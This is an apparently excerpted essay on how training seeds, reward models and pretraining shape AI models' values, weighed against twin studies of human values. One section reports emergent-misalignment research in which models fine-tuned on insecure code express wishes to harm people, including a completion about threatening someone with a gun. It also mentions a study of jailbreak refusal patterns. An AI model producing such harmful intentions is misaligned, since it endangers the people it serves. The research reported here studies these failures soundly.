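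The fine-tuning seed could change the direction of individual biases. When OLMo was fine-tuned on its usual instructions with three different seeds, its scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. T5 scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed between the same runs. Itzhak and colleagues found that averages across seeds were more stable, and conclude that randomness mostly affects how a bias appears, while pretraining sets the underlying pattern. But a developer normally releases only one model, with the bias that its particular seed produced.

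### Reward models

In the experiments with game-playing agents, a programmer wrote the reward function. For language models, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. If it gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

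so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and it can keep that model's leanings.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The base models had the same leanings before they became reward models.

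To rule out differences in later training, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. The two started far apart, moved closer for about the first third of training and then stopped converging. With around 100,000 or more preference pairs, the gap mostly disappeared, but a reward model based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. These results cover two dimensions of value and mostly one-word answers, so such reward models may not disagree to the same extent about longer answers.

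A base model's leanings can also survive when the reward is exactly the same. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the model that results from an idealized version of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalizes moving far from the base model:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one base model answers "love" 40% of the time and "freedom" 60%, while another does the reverse. If "love" earns a reward of 1, "freedom" earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the first model ends up answering "love" 64% of the time and the second 80%. If $\beta$ is 5, both answer "love" at least about 99% of the time. If the two answers earn the same reward, the original difference remains however strong the reward is.

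Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what a pretraining seed does. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, using a different seed for each, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

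On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They agreed much less about new answers. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, both on summarizing posts and on replying helpfully. Two from the same pretraining run agreed more, and larger models did not close the gap. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement by pushing a language model towards answers that its own reward model scored highly but the others often did not.

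Combining five reward models from different pretraining runs gave better results than using one, but all five shared some errors, such as rewarding formulaic layouts too generously.

Pretraining runs also affect refusals. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that refusal patterns correlate at 0.98 between models that share a pretraining run, but at 0.81 between models that share only the pretraining data.

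### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far beyond that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to express a wish to harm people when answering unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If it happened with only some seeds, models given the same narrow training would differ in whether they acquired broadly bad values.

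In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on 12 open models with two seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences on subjects such as violence, deception and power. Another AI model rated each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned with human interests. One sentence began with a betrayal by someone the speaker trusted. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

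The table shows how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
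| Seven others | 4 to 120 | Not significant | Not significant |

So insecure code caused broad misbehaviour under both seeds in two models, under one seed in three, and under neither in seven. These categories exaggerate the effect of the seed, because Llama's 0.99 counts as no effect and Qwen's 1.02 as a clear one. The second seed also produced the larger effect in all five affected models. By chance alone, the same seed would produce the larger effect in all five about one time in 16, so this may be a coincidence. The second seed may instead have put the examples in an order that had a similar effect on every model, but two seeds are too few to tell.

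The result depended much more on the data than on the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. Medical advice is closer to what the test measured, since some of the test sentences concerned human safety, so part of this misalignment may be what the models were directly taught rather than a spread to other subjects.

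The length of training also mattered. Models trained on insecure code usually mastered the task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, but the timing varied with the seed. Qwen3-235B stayed free of significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. Stopping at step 20 could therefore have produced a safe model or a misaligned one, depending on the seed.

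Other work suggests that much of the variation is predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models showed a trained behaviour within the subject of their training, $a$, and outside it, $b$. Across many training settings, the two rates followed approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(b) = c + m\,\Phi^{-1}(a)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. If $c$ were −1 and $m$ were 1, a model that misbehaved in 50% of answers on the trained subject would do so in about 16% of others, and one at 90% would do so in about 61%. Llama and Qwen models of different sizes fell on nearly the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along it, while training only the later layers made the line less steep. If a new seed also just moves a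 model along the line, the broad effect will vary between runs only as much as the narrow lesson does.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning on a narrow task partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The researchers also tried several learning schedules to find a run in which the model learned the task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example.

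Comparing overall rates of misbehaviour could still hide differences between runs. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of misbehaviour. The overall rates also depended on the choice of questions, the judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original GPT-4o study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

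## Whether a shared reward function fixes what is valued

Identical twins often disagree, and so do some networks that differ only in their seeds. Some people conclude that a reward function doesn't settle what a learner comes to value. With twins, the argument runs as follows:

1. Identical twins have the same reward function.
2. They grow up in similar surroundings.
3. They come to value different things.
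4. If a reward function determined what a learner values, two learners with the same reward function and similar surroundings would value the same things.
5. So a reward function doesn't determine what a learner values.

The conclusion follows from the steps before it, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of them.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 is true of the genome but perhaps not of the brain. Twins share the instructions for growing reward circuits, but developmental noise could make the finished circuits differ, and nobody has measured by how much. If people's values simply mirrored the strength of their reward circuits, twins' values would correlate exactly as well as their circuits did, so a correlation below 1 would not be evidence against the view that reward fixes values. This explanation is plausible for authoritarianism, where the Norwegian correlation is 0.84 after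 correction for measurement error. For social dominance, the corrected correlation is 0.38, so noise would have to cause more of the variation in those circuits than genes do, which seems unlikely.

Small differences in reward can still have large effects. Suppose one twin gets a reward of 1.00 from an evening in company and 0.98 from an evening alone, and noise has reversed these numbers for the other. If each settles into whatever is more rewarding, one becomes sociable and the other solitary. Someone who found company twice as rewarding as solitude would be sociable with or without the noise. If twins' differences arise this way, they should disagree mostly about things their shared genes leave them nearly indifferent to.

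Step 2 depends on what counts as similar. Twins who grow up apart usually still share a country and a decade, but small differences in surroundings can matter a lot. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. Two learners could therefore share 98% of their experience and still come to value different things because of the other 2%.

Measurement error accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the Norwegian twins in authoritarianism but less than a quarter of the gap in social dominance, so Step 3 is much better supported for social dominance than for authoritarianism.

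Step 4 is the weakest, because "determined" can mean several things. Write what a learner comes to value as

$$V = f(R, W, N)$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $W$ is the learner's surroundings (the world), and $N$ is chance, including noise in a growing brain and a network's starting weights. If the claim is that $R$ alone fixes $V$, nobody needs twins to refute it. Children in Osaka and Aarhus come to like different foods despite having much the same inborn tastes. If the claim is that $R$ and $W$ together fix $V$, twins can't test it, because no two people have the same $W$. Even without any chance, a tiny difference in $W$ could lead to a large difference in $V$, as a slightly different launch does in a pinball machine.

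Twins do provide evidence about a weaker claim, that $R$ keeps $V$ within a narrow range across the environments people ordinarily encounter. How narrow that range is seems to vary from one value to another.

The argument is cleaner for networks, because two runs have exactly the same reward or loss function and tests of their behaviour usually have little measurement error. The maze agents had the same reward function and similar training mazes, but some came to prefer lines and others gems. So a reward function can leave a learner's goal open. But those agents had stopped learning by the time they met a red line and a yellow gem together, so they never got a reward that favoured either choice, whereas people's inborn reward systems keep working all their lives.

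### Adults who keep learning

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Heritability* and *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, thinks that genes predict adult personality fairly well, while ordinary differences in upbringing have little lasting effect. He also thinks that people acquire their beliefs, goals and preferences by reinforcement learning (RL) during their lives, starting from a largely random state. In his view, the second claim leads to the first, though many people think the two are incompatible. People link the first with evolutionary psychology and the second with B. F. Skinner's behaviorism, two schools that opposed each other.

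He contrasts two stories about how a person learns:

- **Learn-then-get-stuck:** Children pick up patterns of thought and behaviour, then keep them for life whatever happens.
- **Continuous learning:** People keep settling into whatever suits their inborn reward function in their current situation. A girl learns what feels good around her parents, then what feels good around her friends, and later what feels good as an adult in society.

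Byrnes thinks the continuous story is mostly right, but he avoids saying that people maximize their reward. In his view, whether Carol takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her at that moment, which is different from whether she expects it to bring future rewards.

The learning rule from the noughts-and-crosses program can produce either story. Suppose that because of her upbringing, a woman underestimates how much she would enjoy something, and that each time she tries it her estimate moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the truth. After $n$ tries, the share of the original error that remains is

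$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and she tries it once a year, 88% of the error is gone after 20 years. If she tries it once a decade, only 19% is gone, and if she never tries it, all of the error remains. How much error remains therefore depends on how often circumstances lead people to try things. Byrnes thinks this happens often, because adults move house, change jobs, fall in love and meet new people, which he compares to shaking a jar.

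Part of his evidence is that parents' influence fades once children grow up. Koenig's study of religiousness fits this, since the estimated share of variation due to the home fell from 56% to 18%, though the earlier figure relied on participants' memories. But a small share for the home doesn't show that parents have no lasting influence. As Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* points out, anything parents do that makes their children different from each other counts as nonshared environment.

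Byrnes also cites changes in culture, saying that almost everyone in the United States used to oppose gay marriage and now almost nobody does. This exaggerates the change, since a sizeable minority still opposes it, but many people did change their minds as adults. That is good evidence against the idea that people get stuck. It also supports the conclusion of the twin argument, because people's genes did not change much over those decades. If the same inborn reward functions can go with opposite majority opinions, then adults' surroundings greatly influence what they value.

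If the continuous story were complete and twins had the same reward function, identical twins in the same society should become more alike as they age. There is little sign that they do. In Koenig's study, identical twins were no more alike in religiousness as adults than they recalled being while growing up. The Norwegian twins, aged 56 to 71, were less alike in social dominance than the young Germans, even after correction for measurement error, but that comparison is weak because the studies used different questionnaires in different countries.

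Byrnes could reply that older twins live in different circumstances, with different jobs and spouses, and that each has settled into what suits his reward function in those circumstances. This may well be true, but the more adult circumstances matter, the less we can predict what someone will value from the reward function alone.

### Why parents don't control the reward

Byrnes thinks that praise is different from the reward signal inside a child's brain, so the fact that children learn from reward doesn't mean parents can shape them by handing out rewards. A boy who enjoys defiance gets an inner reward whenever he has a defiant thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. His parents may praise him a few times a day, they can't see what he is thinking, and he may not enjoy the praise. These numbers are only illustrative. Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows what kind of inborn reward function would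 make defiant thoughts rewarding. This gap in the account is large because it extends to most of the attitudes that twin researchers measure.

In *Heritability*, he adds that children choose whom to copy. Toddlers admire their parents and somewhat older children, but as they grow they tend to admire their parents less and their friends more. He thinks this makes evolutionary sense, because the interests of parents and children only partly overlap, and because older children are doing things that a younger child will soon need to do.

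If Byrnes is right that people are born with a tendency to copy those they admire, identical twins would share that tendency, but it would make their values depend on who was around to admire. Two boys with exactly the same reward function could come to hold opposite views because one admired a devout cousin and the other an irreverent teammate, even though the reward function was working normally in both.

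### What upbringing can leave behind

Byrnes accepts that some effects of childhood last. Regional accents last a lifetime, and childhood phobias sometimes persist. He also thinks that upbringing matters when people are unlikely to discover something for themselves. For example, the average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana, as an adult, but someone who grew up there has a much higher chance. Growing up there needn't make a person want to live there, but it does make the town a familiar option. By contrast, nearly every adult has tried being dishonest or vain at some point and found out whether it suits them.

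The effect on identical twins depends on how easy a thing is to discover. Suppose both twins would love beekeeping if they tried it, and each has the same chance every year of coming across it, independently of the other.

| Chance of coming across it each year | Chance that a given twin has found it after 40 years | Chance that only one of the two has |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
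| 5% | 87% | 22% |
| 1% | 33% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 8% |

Twins with identical reward functions could still differ in what they value nearly half the time. Real twins would differ less often, because a twin who discovered beekeeping would probably tell the other.

Byrnes applies the same idea to birth order. In a survey of thousands of readers of an online community he belongs to, 72% of those with exactly one sibling were the older sibling, yet studies find that birth order has little or no effect on intelligence and personality. He suggests that younger children spend their time copying their older siblings' more ordinary interests, and so are less likely to find a niche hobby that would suit them. This is only a guess, but it shows how experience could affect what people pursue without changing their temperament.

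A reader who commented on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argued that discovery could be too slow to matter, because the range of possible experiences is so large that someone who could in principle get anywhere might need more than a lifetime to do it. Parents influence where the exploring starts, and early steps may lock in language and even a person's sense of identity. The argument seems right for rare or demanding experiences, but less convincing for broad traits such as sociability, which people get to test every day.

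Another reader's point complicates Byrnes's reading of the twin evidence. Someone who is genetically likely to be small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people, so ordinary learning may make them more anxious even if their reward function is the same as everyone else's. A third reader noted that genes can also influence actions directly, most clearly in reflexes.

Other people's reactions can have the same kind of effect. *Heritability* quotes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then appear to be genes for low IQ. Red-haired twins there would probably have similar troubles even if they grew up in different homes. Identical twins share much more than a reward function, including their looks, strength and speed of learning. Their similarity therefore sets an upper limit on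 how much inherited differences in reward explain, and the true amount could be a good deal lower.

### Shard theory and heritable values

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of how reward builds values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, which Pope and Turner call shards. Suppose a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles. Her brain's reward centre responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led her to tell the joke or to meet the friend. Over time, she develops a "friendship shard" that pushes her towards seeing friends.

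Pope explained the theory's assumptions on the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that the genome specifies how the brain's cortex is laid out at birth but contains little direct information about behaviour, much as an engineer decides how to initialize a network without deciding what it will learn. Most learning then consists of predicting sensory input, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. Like Byrnes, Pope thinks reward continues to guide this learning throughout life.

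Pope also distinguishes a trained system's goals from the standard used to train it. GPT-4 learned by minimizing its errors in predicting text, but he doesn't think minimizing them is its goal. If the same is true of people, a reward function shapes their values but doesn't describe them.

Pope thinks people's values show up both in which plans occur to them and in how they rank plans. When asked how to get somebody's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters rescuing her. Nobody's first idea is an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would technically get her out. Questionnaires mostly measure how people rank options that someone else has listed. Twins could therefore give the same answers and still live differently, because different options occur to them.

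Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticized shard theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022) as a relatively "Blank Slate" account. He argued that a few simple reward circuits, common to everyone and fixed before birth, could not explain the genetic evidence. Political, moral and religious values are partly heritable, and the home people grow up in explains little of the variation. Genetic differences also affect wiring throughout the cortex. The heritability of many traits rises with age, whereas Miller thought shard theory implied it should fall as people gained experience.

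This evidence would be a serious problem for the view that all people have identical reward functions and differ only in their experiences, but it isn't clear that Pope and Turner held that view. They replied that their theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict any particular level of heritability. One of them guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

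Their reply is reasonable, because we can learn very little about a trait's mechanism from its heritability. Mathematical ability is heritable, but people have not been doing algebra for long enough to evolve a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain parts of the brain learn. Divorce is also heritable, according to *Heritability*, and inherited differences in temperament or looks would be enough to explain this without any genetic instructions for divorce.

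Byrnes answered the point about age by suggesting that a child with an inborn sympathy for authoritarian ideas may never hear any at home, then meet them as an adult and find them appealing. Genes would then explain more of the differences among adults than among children, even though the adults had learned their opinions. He also thinks the reward function itself changes as the body matures, most obviously at puberty. If so, identical twins share a programme of change as much as a fixed rule.

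A commenter on Miller's essay objected that heritability could not support the claims Miller based on it. Miller asked what measure would be better. The commenter didn't have one, and agreed that human values are largely genetic.

The remaining disagreement is about how much evolution built in. Miller's field looks for specialized adaptations, such as a system for choosing a mate. Pope and Turner think a few cruder signals, together with learning, can produce most of the same results. Heritability can't settle this, because it measures differences between people. If evolution had given everybody exactly the same built-in fear of something, the heritability of that fear would be zero.

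### Path dependence

Neural network researchers have a similar debate about whether early learning lasts. Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly change how the finished model handles unfamiliar situations, whereas when it is low, different runs produce similar models regardless of the order in which they learned things.

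High path dependence could arise when something a network learns early removes the pressure to learn an alternative. In the two-weight network, for example, once the weights add up to 1, the network makes no more errors on the training data and training stops changing it. Low path dependence could arise when a better solution appears late in training and replaces the earlier ones, so that every run ends with the same solution. Byrnes's learn-then-get-stuck story describes a learner with high path dependence, and his continuous story describes one with low path dependence.

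The degree of path dependence in training affects what a developer can do. If it is high, a check on a half-trained model is informative about the finished one, and an early correction is likely to last, but two companies using nearly the same procedure could end up with models that behave differently. If it is low, the companies' models will be similar, but a trait that looked safe halfway through training may disappear later.

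Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a side, and the experiments described earlier gave mixed results. Fine-tuned BERTs seemed to settle in separate valleys, while the larger PolyPythias models became more alike as training continued. One commenter on their essay argued that the answer depends on the training process, so it makes little sense to ask whether neural networks in general are path-dependent. Someone replied in agreement and added that researchers could treat path dependence as something to adjust.

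The same commenter thought that nobody had shown any training process to have low path dependence, because that would require showing that two models behave alike on practically every input. Similarly, twin sisters who give the same answers to a 40-item questionnaire might still disagree on a question it didn't include.

Hebbar and Hubinger also separate two kinds of consistency: whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and whether one run predicts another. They ask, but don't answer, whether a process that is more consistent in one way is less consistent in the other. The runs in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that kept switching between grammatical rules were inconsistent in both ways, so a single scale from low to high is probably too simple.

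History can also affect values when luck plays no part. Brown and Young could predict many of their maze agents' choices from the agents' training histories. Nobody has a complete history of a person, so in people a predictable effect of experience would look the same as chance.

### Why twin and seed figures are not comparable

It would be convenient to compare a twin correlation of 0.5 with a figure for networks and say which learners their reward functions constrain more. The correlation doesn't allow this, because it is a ratio. Suppose a researcher trains networks of several designs, with several seeds for each, and measures some value. If $B$ is the spread (standard deviation) between designs and $S$ is the spread between seeds of the same design, the correlation between two runs of the same design is

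$$r = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S^2}$$

In the table, the seeds have exactly the same effect in every row.

| Spread between designs, $B$ | Spread between seeds, $S$ | Correlation, $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Two runs of the same design will be almost perfectly correlated if a study includes very different designs, but the correlation might be like that of human twins if it includes only similar ones.

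The same thing happens with the models that Liu and colleagues trained on survey answers. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.042, which gives a correlation of about 0.98 across training mixtures from 0% to 100% Democratic answers. Llama's score rose by about 0.023 per percentage point of Democratic answers when the mixture was close to balanced. If all the mixtures had been in that range, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, $B$ would have been about 0.046 and the correlation about 0.55.

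Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers are an extreme case because they all had the same design, like 60,000 clones of one person rather than 30,000 pairs of twins. Their correlation is therefore zero by definition, even though the best and worst differed in accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

For people, $B$ is the spread between families, which depends on the population. *Heritability* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which aliens kill half of the American population at random with a death ray. The heritability of lifespan would drop sharply, although genes would affect lifespan just as before. Similarly, identical twins' political views could be more highly correlated in a country with fierce political divisions than in one where most people agree, even if the typical gap between twins were the same in both.

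The spread within pairs is a better basis for comparison. For twins whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the population, it is

$$S = \sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

If people's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.2 and twins correlated at 0.5, $S$ would be about 0.14, more than three times Llama's 0.042. But that comparison would mean something only if the people and models had answered the same questions and researchers had removed measurement error from both figures. Even then, a larger $S$ for twins could reflect differences in their lives rather than their brains.

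### Values that nearly everyone shares

Econlib (2011) explains heritability with twins who were separated at birth. If the heritability of a trait is 0.4 and you are one standard deviation above average, you should expect your twin to be 0.4 standard deviations above average. This prediction is relative to the average and gives no information about where the average is or why it is there.

For example, suppose researchers ask people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they mind being in pain. The average answer is 95, the standard deviation is 2, and twins' answers are completely uncorrelated. They then ask about the importance of tradition, where the standard deviation is 25 and twins correlate at 0.8. The root-mean-square gap between twins is

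$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

which is about 3 points for pain and about 16 for tradition. The twins agree far more closely about pain, even though the correlation for pain is zero.

Almost everybody dislikes pain and wants friends. These may be the values that an inborn reward function does most to produce, and twin studies miss them because people differ so little in them. They could also be common for another reason, such as every society teaching them. Neither a twin correlation nor heritability can distinguish these explanations. People need a human brain to learn any native language, but *Heritability* notes that the heritability of native language is zero, because people would still speak as many native languages as they do now if everyone had the same DNA.

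Correlations also miss changes that affect everyone. If every citizen's support for gay marriage rose by 40 points, the twin correlations would stay the same. Byrnes agrees that twin studies are limited in this way, since they cover people in broadly similar circumstances. He has said that a person would probably have quite different goals from an identical twin who had spent his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people.

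To measure how much a reward function contributes to values that everyone shares, researchers would need to compare learners with very different reward functions in the same environment. They can't do this with people, but with networks they can change the reward and keep everything else the same.

### Broad concerns and particular opinions

A reward function might determine what people care about in general but not their opinions on particular subjects. Byrnes gives the example of somebody who likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things. There isn't a gene for each of these. Genes probably affect the person's sense of taste and beauty, while experiences such as a first kiss by the river account for the rest. He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything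 an adult likes would take millions or billions. The figures are speculative, but the gap must be large.

Opinions also depend on beliefs about facts. Suppose two sisters care equally about protecting people from murder. One believes the death penalty deters murderers and supports it, while the other believes it doesn't and opposes it. They would answer a survey question about the death penalty differently even if their reward function had completely fixed their concern for protecting people from murder.

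Some evidence from twins fits this distinction. *Heritability* cites a 2012 study by Hatemi and McDermott, which found that the shared environment strongly affects which political party people identify with but not how liberal or conservative they are. Eaves and colleagues found in 1990 that the shared environment also strongly affects which religion people belong to. People often seem to get a party or a church from where they grew up, then find a position within it that suits their temperament. Identical twins raised apart, one in a Catholic family and the other in a Baptist family, could be equally devout.

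The distinction doesn't work everywhere, though. Social dominance is a very broad attitude, since it concerns whether some groups should stand above others. But its corrected correlation between the Norwegian twins was only 0.38, compared with 0.84 for authoritarianism, which is similarly broad. So people with the same genes can differ a good deal even in a general concern.

Someone who thinks a shared reward function fixes what is valued could also use this distinction to explain away any disagreement between twins, by calling its subject a particular opinion and the agreement underneath it a broad concern. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide in advance which questions measure broad concerns and which measure particular opinions, make the two sets equally reliable, and then check whether identical twins are more alike on the questions about broad concerns. The Minnesota figures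 can't settle the matter, because the single questions were probably less reliable than the scales.
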